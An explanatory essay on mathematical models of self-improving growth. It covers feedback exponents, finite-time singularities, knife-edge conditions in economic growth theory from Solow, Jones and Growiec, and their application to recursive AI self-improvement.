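# Why steady exponential growth is a special case in models of self-improvement

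## The growth equation and its three outcomes

A model of self-improvement describes something whose present level affects how fast that level rises. Money in a savings account grows this way because the interest joins the balance and earns interest too. Human population is another example, because more people have more children and also think of more ways to grow food. Most recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies already use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation, and if each generation does this work better than the last, each improvement helps produce the next. Writers on AI call this recursive self-improvement.

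If a system's ability also sets how fast it improves, its growth can be steady, speed up or slow down. In the simplest model, a single exponent determines which happens, and growth is steady only when that exponent is exactly one. Growth economists worked out how restrictive this condition is, and writers on AI have since inferred that self-improving AI should either accelerate or slow down.

A feedback loop can keep the growth rate constant, raise it or lower it. Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a small numerical example. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output a year, and a tenth of the output is added to the input. Input then grows by 2 units a year, or 1 per cent. If output has doubled to 40 when input reaches 400, 4 units go back in and growth is still 1 per cent. If output has instead risen to 80, 8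 units go back in and growth is 2 per cent. If output then quadruples again, to 320, when input reaches 800, growth is 4 per cent. The example can also be altered so that growth slows. If 400 units of input produce only 30 units of output, 3 go back in and growth falls to 0.75 per cent, even though the system adds more input each year than it did at first.

### The equation and its solution

The percentages in this example are growth rates. The growth rate g of a quantity is its change per unit of time divided by its level. Steady exponential growth means a constant positive growth rate, so the quantity doubles at equal intervals. Adding the same amount every year makes the growth rate fall, because 2 units are 1 per cent of 200 but only half a per cent of 400.

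The usual way to write the loop down is a differential equation:

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is the system's level, which might stand for a population, a stock of knowledge or the efficiency with which AI software uses its computer chips. The left-hand side is the speed at which A is rising. The positive constant k sets the overall pace, and p is the feedback exponent. Many economists write p as φ, and some writers on AI write it as r. Doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p. In Forethought's example, each doubling of the stock doubles the speed when p is one and quadruples it when p is two.

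The exponent must include every way that A affects its own improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that economists often restrict the power on A itself to one or less, but that another factor in the equation, such as the amount of labour, usually grows with A too. Including this second effect can bring the total power above one.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

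g = k·A^(p−1)

When p is above one, the exponent on the right is positive, so the growth rate rises as A grows. When p is below one, the exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as A grows. A drops out of the equation only when p = 1, which leaves g = k at every level of A.

To find A at each date, put everything that involves A on one side, dA/A^p = k·dt, and integrate from a starting level A0 at time zero. For any p other than one this yields A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t. Now divide through by A0^(1−p) and write g0 for the initial growth rate, which is k·A0^(p−1). The result is

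A(t) = A0·[1 − (p−1)·g0·t]^(−1/(p−1))

The formula divides by zero at p = 1, but as p approaches one it approaches the ordinary exponential, A0·e^(g0·t). Solving the original equation directly at p = 1 gives the same result. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, gives the same solution for exponents below one, with 1−p as a "damping coefficient" that measures how quickly growth slows.

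Along these paths, the reciprocal of the growth rate changes by the same amount every year: 1/g = 1/g0 − (p−1)·t. If p is above one, the reciprocal shrinks until it reaches zero, when the growth rate becomes infinite. If p is below one, the reciprocal increases forever, so the growth rate falls toward zero.

### Below, at and above one

The table gives A as a multiple of its starting level for three values of the exponent, with an initial growth rate of 1 per year in each case. This rate is continuous, so A would multiply by e, about 2.7, over a full year if the rate stayed constant.

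| Years elapsed | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | no solution |

After one year, the paths would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements. After four years, A has multiplied by about 19 at p = 0.8, 55 at p = 1 and 3,125 at p = 1.2. The growth rates have spread to 0.56, 1 and 5 per year, respectively.

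The spread comes from how the doubling time changes. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 1, every doubling takes a little over eight months. At p = 0.8, each takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. At p = 1.2, each takes about 13 per cent less time, and because the intervals shrink by a fixed proportion, infinitely many of them fit into a finite span, here exactly five years.

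When p = 0.8, the growth rate falls over time, but A still rises without limit. After a century the growth rate has dropped from 100 per cent to just under 5 per cent a year, and A has reached about four million times its starting level. In the long run A grows in proportion to a power of time, t^(1/(1−p)), which is the fifth power when p is 0.8, the square when p is one half, and a straight line when p is zero. A grows without limit even when p is negative, which means that each advance makes the next one slower in absolute terms.

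A variable can grow without limit even as its growth rate falls to zero, though Growiec remarks that economists sometimes assume it must stay below some finite value. The outcome depends on how fast the growth rate falls. When p is below one, the growth rate eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. A sum of terms like 1/t has no upper limit, so the accumulated growth has none either, and A rises past any finite value. If the growth rate instead started at the same 1 per year and halved every year, it would fall much faster, and A would level off at a little over four times its starting value.

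The exponent alone doesn't determine how fast a system grows at any given moment, because k and the starting level also matter. An eighteenfold increase in four years is slow only compared with the other columns of the table. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that AI research can progress rapidly without being self-amplifying, and that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Ord adds that a speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. If AI researchers made everything happen ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

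### What a finite-time singularity means

When p is above one, the bracket in the solution shrinks to zero at t* = 1/[(p−1)·g0] and A becomes infinite, which is called a finite-time singularity. If g0 is 1 per year, this happens at year ten for p = 1.1, year five for p = 1.2 and year one for p = 2. Futurists have used "singularity" for various turning points in the history of technology, often with a mystical undertone, as Ord complains. Here it means only that A passes every finite level before t* and that the equation describes nothing after t*.

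A singularity means that the model must fail before t*, because some influence that the equation leaves out will have taken over by then. It is not a forecast that something real will become infinite, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that. Exponential models have a similar weakness, since most real exponentials turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, but they are still useful.

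Suppose that a hard ceiling stops A at 100,000 times its starting level, and that the equation holds until then. At p = 1.2, A reaches the ceiling after 4.5 years, half a year before the singularity would have occurred. At p = 1 it takes 11.5 years, and at p = 0.8 it takes 45. The ceiling keeps A finite, but the time needed to reach it still varies tenfold across these exponents.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defends models with singularities on the ground that a model may be wrong over all time and still describe growth precisely over a limited interval. World population is the standard example. By Forethought's figures, it was about 200 million two thousand years ago and took 1,100 years to double. The next doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, the last ending around the year 2000. A curve with p above one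 fits most of that record. But as the growth economist Charles Jones notes, accelerating population growth contradicts the demographic transition of the last century, in which people began to have fewer children and population growth rates levelled off and then declined.

Sometimes an infinite value is harmless, because it comes from the choice of measure. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a machine's mean time between failures. If that figure goes to infinity on some date, the machine now gets every answer right, and its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent.

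Growth can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. Growth is super-exponential when its rate rises without bound. In the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, super-exponential growth always ends in a singularity, so the two are easy to confuse. Growiec and Ord both give a counterexample outside that family, dA/dt = k·A·ln A. If A starts above one, its growth rate, k·ln A, rises forever, but A is finite at every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential.

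### The argument in three steps

What sets p = 1 apart from the other two outcomes is how little room it has. A knife-edge condition is a requirement on a model's parameters that fails under arbitrarily small changes to them. Growiec's formal definition is that the set of parameter values which meet the condition has an empty interior, meaning that next to any value that meets it, as close as one likes, there are values that do not. The requirement p = 1 is of this kind, because 1.000001 already violates it. The requirement that p be greater than one is not, since a system with p at 1.2 could move to 1.19 or 1.21 and still satisfy it. (The phrase "knife-edge" came into growth theory from the models of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar.)

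The case against steady growth then runs as follows.

1. Steady exponential growth needs p = 1.
2. Nothing makes p exactly one.
3. So expect acceleration or deceleration.

Step 1 comes from Jones and Growiec. In *Population and Ideas*, Jones (1998) wrote that all growth models are in some sense linear (economists' term for an exponent of one) and that this linearity needs a convincing justification. Growiec later proved a general version for models with many variables. For the single equation above, algebra is enough, since the growth rate is k·A^(p−1), which stays constant as A grows only if p is one.

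Algebra cannot establish Step 2, because it is a claim about the world. In Growiec's cautious statement of the economists' version, there is no prior reason to believe that the exponent equals one. Measurement cannot settle the question, because no data set can rule out a sufficiently small departure from one. The step therefore depends on whether anyone can find a process that would hold the exponent at one. Jones thought human reproduction was a candidate, since twice as many people have, other things equal, twice as many children.

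Step 3 leaves the direction open, and much recent economic work on AI tries to settle it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the loops are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

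Replies to the argument mostly accept step 1 and dispute one of the others. A critic of step 2 can look for a reason why the exponent should be one, as Jones did, or for a balancing mechanism, a process that pulls the growth rate back to a constant value over a whole range of parameter values, so that no parameter needs an exact value. A critic of step 3 can grant that p is not exactly one but argue that the difference matters little within any period people care about. With p at 1.001 and the growth rate of the worked example, the singularity is a thousand years away. The exponent may also change as growth proceeds, so a system could accelerate for a while, slow down later, and look steady for much of the time between.

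## Jones's linearity critique

Economists met an exact condition of this kind in the 1940s, in the growth models of Harrod and Domar. Both assumed that output is proportional to capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and that people save a fixed share of output, which becomes new capital. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, explained that steady growth then requires an exact equality between numbers that come from unrelated sources. Suppose people save 12 per cent of output, and a year's output equals a quarter of the capital stock. Capital and output then both grow by 3 per cent a year. But the number of workers and the output each one can produce also grow, independently of saving. If those two growth rates add up to 2 per cent, the economy runs out of workers, and if they add up to 4 per cent, unemployment rises without end.

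Solow's 1956 model, usually called the neoclassical model, removed this condition by letting the ratio of output to capital vary. When workers become scarce, wages rise relative to the cost of capital, so firms use more capital per worker. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, so capital growth slows until the workforce can keep up. This mechanism balances the growth of capital and labor over a range of saving rates.

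The same diminishing returns prevent capital from sustaining growth in income per person. An economy that starts to save more grows faster for a while and then returns to its old growth rate. Lasting growth has to come from better technology, and the standard version of the model assumes that technology improves by a constant percentage each year, which is the equation dA/dt = k·A^p with p set to one.

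### The linear equation in each model

Later models tried to explain growth from within. The AK model, which Marvin Frankel developed in 1962 and Sergio Rebelo revived in 1991, drops the assumption of diminishing returns to capital. In Hirofumi Uzawa and Robert Lucas's model, people keep adding to their skills, which economists call human capital. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, researchers keep adding to a stock of ideas. In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), a chapter for the *Handbook of Economic Growth*, Jones observed that such models differ mainly in which variable they put into a linear equation.

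| Model | What grows | Equation that must be linear |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclassical (Solow) | technology, A | dA/dt = g·A |
| AK (Frankel, Rebelo) | capital, K | dK/dt = s·K |
| Human capital (Uzawa, Lucas) | skill per person, h | dh/dt = u·h |
| Ideas (Romer) | knowledge, A | dA/dt = δ·L·A |
| Semi-endogenous (Jones) | population, N | dN/dt = (b − d)·N |

Here s is the share of output that people save, u is the time they spend studying, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and b and d are the birth and death rates. The AK equation measures capital in units that each produce one unit of output a year. The condition applies only in the long run, so an equation may start out curved if it eventually becomes linear.

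In 1994, Solow criticized models that assume constant returns to capital, defined broadly enough to include skills. Lucas had already pointed out that slightly diminishing returns would end permanent growth. Solow had not seen anyone acknowledge that slightly increasing returns would undermine the models just as much, by making growth accelerate.

His example sets the exponent on capital at 1.05, so a 20 per cent increase in capital raises output by a little over 21 per cent. He thought this departure from constant returns might be impossible to detect in data. He assumed that people invest a tenth of output and that the capital stock is worth about one year's output, so capital starts out growing at 10 per cent a year. The formula for the date of the singularity, 1/[(p−1)·g0], then gives 1/(0.05 × 0.1), or 200 years, for a country like Germany or France to reach infinite output.

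The date of the singularity depends on the assumptions. If capital were worth three years' output, initial growth would be about 3.3 per cent and the singularity would be 600 years away. Solow did not want anyone to take the calculation literally. He was showing that moving the date far enough away to be harmless, say a million years, would require an exponent of 1.00001 on his figures, which is too close to one for anyone to tell the difference. He wrote that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect returns to be exactly constant by luck.

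Solow was more hopeful about models of research, but he saw economists making the same assumption in them without noticing. Suppose firms produce innovations at a steady rate. If each one raises productivity by 1 per cent, the exponent on existing productivity is one, and a country that pays for more innovations each year grows at a permanently higher rate. If each one adds a fixed amount instead, the exponent is zero and the growth rate falls as productivity rises. Solow said he did not know which assumption was better. He objected to economists who chose the first and then treated lasting growth as something they had proved.

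### Jones's objection to Romer

In Romer's equation, dA/dt = δ·L·A, the growth rate of A is δ·L, so doubling the number of researchers, L, should double the growth rate. Economists call this a scale effect. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicts it. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while income per person grew no faster than before. Under Romer's equation, a growth rate that started at 2 per cent a year would have risen above 10 per cent. Population growth explains only part of the increase in researchers, since Jones (2002) found that the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75 per cent.

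Steady growth in Romer's model also requires a constant number of researchers, even when the exponent on knowledge is exactly one. If that number grows by a fixed percentage each year, so does the growth rate, and knowledge grows as the exponential of an exponential.

Jones's alternative keeps Romer's idea that research produces growth but frees the two exponents:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ, with φ below one

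The exponent λ measures research returns, the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when research effort rises by one per cent. It is below one if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and negative if the easiest ideas were found first, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond where fewer fish remain. Unlike the feedback exponent p, φ includes only this direct effect.

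To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides by A:

g = δ·L^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose a fixed share of the population works in research, so that L grows at the population growth rate, n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. The growth rate is constant when the two are equal, which gives

g = λn/(1−φ)

If g is above this value, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator and g falls. If g is below it, g rises. Growth therefore settles at the same rate from any starting point, and steady growth does not require φ to take an exact value. With population growing by 1 per cent a year and λ equal to one, knowledge eventually grows by 2 per cent a year if φ is 0.5, by 1 per cent if φ is zero and by half a per cent if φ is −1.

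Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because research inside the model produces the growth but the long-run rate depends on the growth of an input set outside the model, here population. In this model, a government cannot permanently raise the growth rate by moving more people into research. If λ is one and φ is 0.5, doubling the share of people who do research speeds up growth for a time. Growth then returns to 2 per cent, with knowledge eventually four times as high as it would otherwise have been. Jones counted the lack of a permanent effect on growth in the model's favour, because growth in several rich countries had barely changed over decades in which their tax systems changed a great deal.

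The research data are strong evidence against Romer's equation as he wrote it. They are weaker evidence that φ is below one, because later models keep φ at one and avoid the scale effect by spreading researchers over a growing variety of products. Growiec cites Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt (2007) and Jakob Madsen (2008) as evidence that these models describe growth well, perhaps better than Jones's does.

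### Where the linear equation belongs

Jones's model does not need a linear equation for knowledge because its equation for population is linear. If the population growth rate n were not constant, the long-run growth rate λn/(1−φ) would not be constant either. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones concedes that any model of sustained exponential growth requires a knife-edge condition, and adds that economists do not always appreciate this. Other economists have named discomfort with this condition as one reason models of endogenous growth did not catch on in the 1960s. But Jones writes that the neoclassical model is open to the same criticism, since it assumes linear technology without giving a reason.

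Jones saw two options. Economists could stop asking for models with steady growth, but the United States had grown at a fairly steady rate for 125 years, and he thought any model that matched this would need an equation close to linear. He preferred the second option, which was to treat the critique as a test in which anyone who proposes a linear equation should explain why it is linear or find evidence that it is.

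Jones's test is to hold everyone's behaviour fixed, double the variable and ask whether its yearly increase doubles too.

The exponent on capital is normally less than one. Without spillovers between firms, it equals capital's share of income, about a third. Counting skills as capital raises it somewhat, but only spillovers of exactly the right size would bring it to one.

For skills, Jones considers someone who studies ten hours a week. Those hours would seem to add about the same amount of skill whether the person knows little or a lot, which would make the exponent on existing skill zero. Each additional year of schooling raises wages by a roughly constant percentage, which seems to favour an exponent of one. However, following Mark Bils and Peter Klenow, Jones attributes that pattern to the time spent in school, which leaves the exponent undetermined.

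Jones can think of reasons for the exponent on knowledge to be positive, negative or zero, but he finds little intuition or evidence for a value of exactly one.

Linearity is easier to justify for population, since with behaviour held fixed people reproduce in proportion to their number, as Jones put it in *Population and Ideas*. Population growth alone would not make anyone richer, so the model also relies on many people being able to use the same idea at once. A factory that copies the design of a computer chip leaves the design intact for every other factory. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per head, and a larger population adds more ideas to that stock.

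Jones calls population growth the least objectionable place for the linear equation. Besides the argument from reproduction, he points out that a model that uses observed population growth can produce sustained exponential growth without any other linear equation.

His own accounting makes this second reason less persuasive for the United States. He attributes only about 20 per cent of American growth after the Second World War to rising population in the countries that produce new ideas, and the other 80 per cent to rising education levels and a growing share of workers in research. Neither can rise forever, but while they rise smoothly they can hold growth at a constant rate above its long-run level. So most of the steady growth the model was supposed to explain came from temporary sources. Growth could slow considerably once these run out, although Jones notes that the research share is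 still small and that China and India could add many more researchers.

### Objections to linear population growth

Solow doubted that the equation for population growth is linear. In a 2003 comment that Growiec quotes, he wrote that birth rates probably depend on population size, which would make the equation nonlinear. He argued that fertility in rich societies is a social phenomenon and that social and environmental pressures can produce logistic curves, which rise quickly at first and then level off. Growiec adds that biologists usually describe isolated animal populations with such curves, and asks whether people are really so different.

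Jones's test does not address this objection, because the test holds behaviour fixed. If a larger population makes housing scarcer and couples respond by having fewer children, doubling the population less than doubles the number of births. The feedback exponent has to include that response. Jones shows that reproduction is linear when behaviour is fixed, but steady growth also requires that behaviour not change with population size.

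A separate worry is that the birth rate may not stay above the death rate. The equation dN/dt = (b − d)·N is linear whether b − d is positive, zero or negative, and Jones acknowledges that linearity does not guarantee growth. In a 2001 model, he assumed that population growth eventually stops. If it does, L is constant and his knowledge equation becomes the single equation with p equal to φ, so the growth rate of knowledge falls towards zero while knowledge still rises without limit. If population instead shrinks by a constant percentage each year, all future research effort adds up to a finite amount and knowledge levels off.

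The possibility was already clear when Jones was writing. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, cited United Nations projections that the G7 countries would have about as many people in 2050 as in 1998, even with immigration. In a model that relies on population growth, these projections imply that growth in living standards will eventually fade.

### Replies to the critique

Dalgaard and Kreiner argue that the choice between Romer and Jones depends too much on a convenient formula. In their view, the deciding factor is the growth rate of knowledge when the stock of knowledge is already very large. If that rate approaches a positive limit with a fixed number of researchers, growth can continue without more people. They see no obvious reason why one more piece of information should become useless for finding new ideas just because a lot of information already exists.

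Dalgaard and Kreiner's example lets existing knowledge and researchers substitute for each other. When substitution is easy, accumulated knowledge can increasingly replace researchers, and the growth rate falls towards a positive floor that does not depend on population. When it is hard, researchers become the bottleneck, and the growth rate moves towards that of the population. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other, and the dividing line between the two cases is an elasticity of one. Jones's formula has an elasticity of exactly one, so Dalgaard and Kreiner can raise his own objection against it and ask why anyone should expect that value.

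This is a fair criticism of the formula, but the example also relies on an exact condition, that doubling both knowledge and researchers exactly doubles the flow of new ideas. Suppose substitution is easy and the number of researchers is fixed. Growth then has a positive floor only if that condition holds. It would accelerate without limit if doubling both inputs slightly more than doubled the flow, and fade if the increase were slightly smaller than that.

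Another reply is that economists should worry less about such conditions. Temple (2003), in *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories*, argues that growth theory puts too much weight on the long run. He says this leads researchers to pay too much attention to knife-edge assumptions, and that they may adopt models, or interpretations of the evidence, that are not wholly sensible. On this view, requiring an exact condition is a poor reason to dismiss a model that describes the period of interest well.

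Solow's example gives some support to this view. With an exponent of 1.05, the growth rate rises from 10 per cent to only about 11 per cent in the first twenty years, so a model with constant returns would be a good approximation over that period, even though the two paths eventually diverge. Jones allows for this too, since he asks whether each exponent is approximately one. But a model's accuracy over twenty years is no reason to expect steady growth for two hundred, because the exponent has to be closer to one for the approximation to hold over a longer period.

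## Growiec's theorem and the case of several growing quantities

Jones accepted that some equation has to be linear and looked for the best place to put the linearity. Growiec (2007), in *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, proved that steady exponential growth requires at least one knife-edge condition, meaning one that must hold exactly, however many quantities a model contains. The result therefore applies to an economy in which many quantities raise one another. Several loops, none of them exactly linear, can combine to give steady growth only if such a condition holds.

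Growiec concluded that a linear equation is not a valid reason to reject a growth model. A critic who consistently rejected models for that reason would have to reject every model with steady growth, including Jones's.

### Why steady growth needs a singular matrix

Suppose a model follows n quantities, X1 to Xn, and their present levels determine how fast each of them grows. Write the levels as a list, X, and the growth rates as a list, F(X). As the levels change, the growth rates change too, and by the chain rule

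dF(X)/dt = DF(X)·dX/dt

Here DF(X) is a matrix, a square table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the growth rate of quantity i with respect to the level of quantity j.

Steady growth means that the growth rates stay constant, so the left-hand side is zero. But dX/dt is not zero, because at least one quantity is growing. The matrix therefore turns a list of numbers that are not all zero into a list of zeros. A matrix that can do this is called singular, and a matrix is singular exactly when its determinant is zero. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc.

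With a single quantity, the matrix has one entry, k·(p−1)·A^(p−2), which is the derivative of k·A^(p−1). This is zero only when p = 1, so the theorem gives the familiar condition for steady exponential growth.

The requirement that the determinant be zero is an exact equation, which small changes to the matrix can break. Adding the same non-zero number to each entry on a singular matrix's main diagonal makes the determinant non-zero, provided the number is small enough. The set of singular matrices therefore has an empty interior, so the requirement is a knife-edge condition by Growiec's definition.

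The matrix has to be singular at every point on the path. A growth rate that rises and later falls is constant for an instant at its peak, even if no parameter has a special value.

In Jones's model the exact condition is easy to miss. Population N grows at the constant rate n, and knowledge A grows at the rate δ·N^λ·A^(φ−1). The matrix is easier to read in percentages, where each entry gives the percentage change in a growth rate when one quantity rises by 1 per cent. (Switching to percentages rescales the rows and columns, which does not affect whether the determinant is zero.)

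| | Population rises 1% | Knowledge rises 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of population | 0 | 0 |
| Growth rate of knowledge | λ | φ − 1 |

The determinant is zero for all values of λ and φ, because the linear population equation makes every entry in the top row zero. If the exponent in that equation were 1.01 instead of one, the top left entry would be 0.01 and the determinant would be 0.01·(φ−1). Since φ is below one, this determinant would be nonzero and steady growth would be impossible.

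A zero determinant is necessary for steady growth but not sufficient. In Romer's model with a growing population, the determinant is zero but growth still accelerates. A zero determinant guarantees only that some combination of changes would leave every growth rate unchanged, and in this case that combination requires a constant population.

The exact condition can also concern something other than an exponent. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that the neoclassical model has balanced growth only if better technology acts exactly as if it multiplied the number of workers, or if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one. Growiec counts both as knife-edge conditions.

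The theorem also covers models in which the level and speed of a quantity together determine its acceleration. Treating the speed as another quantity with its own equation turns such a model into a longer list of first-order equations. With one quantity, steady growth then requires that doubling both its level and its speed doubles its acceleration. In a model that moves in yearly steps, steady growth requires a constant ratio of next year's level to this year's. If A rises each year by k·A^p, that ratio is 1 + k·A^(p−1), which again is constant only when p = 1. Even when p is above one, A is finite after every step, so such a model has no finite-time singularity.

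### Capital and ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out the condition for two quantities in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their example, new ideas raise output, people invest part of the output in capital, and capital in turn helps to produce new ideas. Without depreciation, the equations are

dK/dt = c1·A^σ·K^α

dA/dt = c2·K^κ·A^φ

K is capital and A is the stock of ideas. The constants c1 and c2 absorb the saving rate, the number of workers and the amount of human research effort, which stay fixed in this example. The exponent σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. The exponent α represents the share of tasks that machines perform in producing goods, and κ represents their share in research. As in Jones's model, φ measures the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones. All the exponents except σ are below one.

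Dividing each equation by its own quantity gives the growth rates, g_K = c1·A^σ·K^(α−1) and g_A = c2·K^κ·A^(φ−1). Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how fast the growth rates themselves change in percentage terms:

- g_K changes at the rate σ·g_A − (1−α)·g_K
- g_A changes at the rate κ·g_K − (1−φ)·g_A

Steady growth requires both to be zero. From the equation for capital, g_K = [σ/(1−α)]·g_A. From the equation for ideas, g_A = [κ/(1−φ)]·g_K. Substituting one into the other gives g_K = γ·g_K, where

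γ = [σ/(1−α)]·[κ/(1−φ)]

so positive steady growth is possible only if γ = 1. The determinant of the matrix is (1−α)·(1−φ) − σ·κ, which is zero under the same condition.

The number γ is the loop gain. If something outside the model made ideas grow by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate of capital would settle at σ/(1−α) per cent, for the same reason that growth settles in Jones's model. If capital were instead made to grow by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate of ideas would settle at κ/(1−φ) per cent. The product of these two ratios is γ, the effect of a full trip around the loop, allowing for diminishing returns in each equation.

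Aghion and his co-authors consider the case where α, κ and φ are all one half. The loop gain is then 2σ, and the threshold is σ = 1/2. If κ may vary as well as σ, the condition becomes σ·κ = 1/4, which is a curve in the (σ, κ) plane. The curve has no area, while the conditions γ > 1 and γ < 1 each hold over a whole region. Any circle around a point on the curve, however small, therefore contains points where growth accelerates and points where it slows.

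The two-quantity system also has a feedback exponent p, like the single equation, because the ratio of the two growth rates converges. Subtracting one rate of change from the other shows that g_K/g_A rises when it is below (1−φ+σ)/(1−α+κ) and falls when it is above. With the other exponents at one half, this limiting ratio is 0.5 + σ. At σ = 0.6, for example, capital eventually grows 1.1 times as fast as ideas, so K is roughly proportional to A^1.1. Substituting this into the equation for ideas turns K^0.5·A^0.5 into A^1.05, so p is 1.05.

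| σ | Loop gain γ | Feedback exponent p for ideas | Growth rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.95 | falls towards zero |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | constant |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.05 | infinite at a finite date |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | infinite at a finite date |

Over a wide range of exponents, the model brings the growth rates of capital and ideas into a fixed proportion. Steady growth also requires γ to be exactly one, because otherwise both rates drift up or down together.

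The loop gain γ and p are always on the same side of one, but in this table γ is further from one, so it can make a singularity seem closer than it is. When the loop gain is 1.2, for example, p is 1.05. If ideas start out growing at 2 per cent a year, with the two growth rates already in proportion, the singularity is then 1/(0.05 × 0.02), or 1,000 years, away.

Growth can explode even when the own-knowledge exponent φ is not close to one. Aghion and colleagues also describe an economy in which capital does all the research and goods are produced with only labour and ideas. This corresponds to σ = 1, α = 0 and κ = 1, so γ is 1/(1−φ) and the knife-edge is at φ = 0. If a fixed number of human researchers did all the research instead, the knife-edge would be at φ = 1. For any φ between 0 and 1, growth explodes in the first model and fades in the second.

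Aghion and his co-authors used the case with exponents of one half to show that a singularity does not require machines to perform every task. This result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being one. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the tasks humans still perform become a bottleneck, and growth rates do not explode until machines can do everything.

### The proof of the explosive case

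Growiec's theorem rules out steady growth when γ differs from one, but it does not show that a γ above one leads to a singularity. Aghion and his co-authors gave a flawed proof of this. They multiplied the two growth rates together and argued that the larger rate must rise at least as fast as its own quantity raised to the power (γ−1)/2. In his annotated copy, Jones marks the last step of the calculation as wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof.

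The conclusion was right, but the proof overstated the acceleration. At σ = 0.6 with the other exponents at one half, capital grows faster than ideas, and the proof implies that capital's growth rate rises at least as fast as K^0.1. It actually rises roughly as K^0.045, which is still enough for a singularity.

Jones suspected that a simpler proof than Trammell's existed, and in December 2025 he gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model. He published the model's answer in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), where he called the answer elegant and wrote that he wished he had thought of it in 2017.

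The proof changes the units in which it measures capital and ideas. Let x = K^(1−α) and y = A^(1−φ). This removes each quantity's effect on its own growth and leaves only the effects that run between them:

- dx/dt is proportional to y^v, with v = σ/(1−φ)
- dy/dt is proportional to x^m, with m = κ/(1−α)

The product of m and v is γ. The proof then eliminates x, which leaves a single inequality that holds once y is large enough:

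dy/dt ≥ C·y^η, with η = m·(v+1)/(m+1)

C is a positive constant. Multiplying out shows that η is above one exactly when m·v is above one, which is when γ is above one. With an exponent above one, the solution to the single equation reaches infinity at a finite date, and so does y, because it rises at least as fast. Depreciation does not change the threshold, because at high levels the loss of a fixed share of capital is small compared with the feedback.

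At σ = 0.6, η is 1.1, while the table gives p as 1.05. Both are correct because y is the square root of A here. Measuring a quantity by one of its powers changes the exponent but cannot move it from above 1 to below 1, or the reverse.

### Patterns other than exponential growth

In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) proposed a more general pattern, regular growth, that does not need the exact condition exponential growth requires. Under regular growth, the growth rate falls at a percentage rate proportional to the growth rate itself. The constant of proportionality is the damping coefficient, 1−p, which ranges from zero for exponential growth to infinity for no growth.

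Their main reason was that population cannot grow forever. Jones's model predicts that economic growth fades once population stops growing, and economists tended to treat that as stagnation. Groth and his co-authors quote Alwyn Young, who wrote in 1998 that development "grinds to a halt" if knowledge has too weak an effect on further research.

Whether income instead keeps rising without limit depends on whether people keep doing research. Groth and his co-authors study a planner who decides how many workers do research, with a constant population and φ below one. If the planner gives future generations less weight than present ones, all workers eventually move into production and growth stops. A planner who weights all generations equally can keep some workers in research, which produces regular growth.

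Groth and colleagues report that the pattern fits data on income per person in rich countries after the Second World War remarkably well. Their estimates of the damping coefficient range from 0.17 for the United Kingdom (p = 0.83) to 1.43 for Germany (p = −0.43). On the fitted curves, German growth falls from 12.4 per cent a year in 1951 to about 1.3 per cent fifty years later, and British growth from 2.3 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. But growth would also have slowed in a country that was recovering from the war and returning to steady exponential growth, and they do not claim that the data favour their explanation.

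Regular growth allows a whole range of exponents, but Groth and his co-authors acknowledge that it reduces the number of knife-edge conditions without eliminating them. They credit Growiec's comments with teaching them the difference. Growiec's 2010 paper extended his theorem to any sufficiently smooth pattern that a modeller fixes in advance. The set of models that exactly produce such a pattern has an empty interior among all smooth models, as does the set of models with steady exponential growth.

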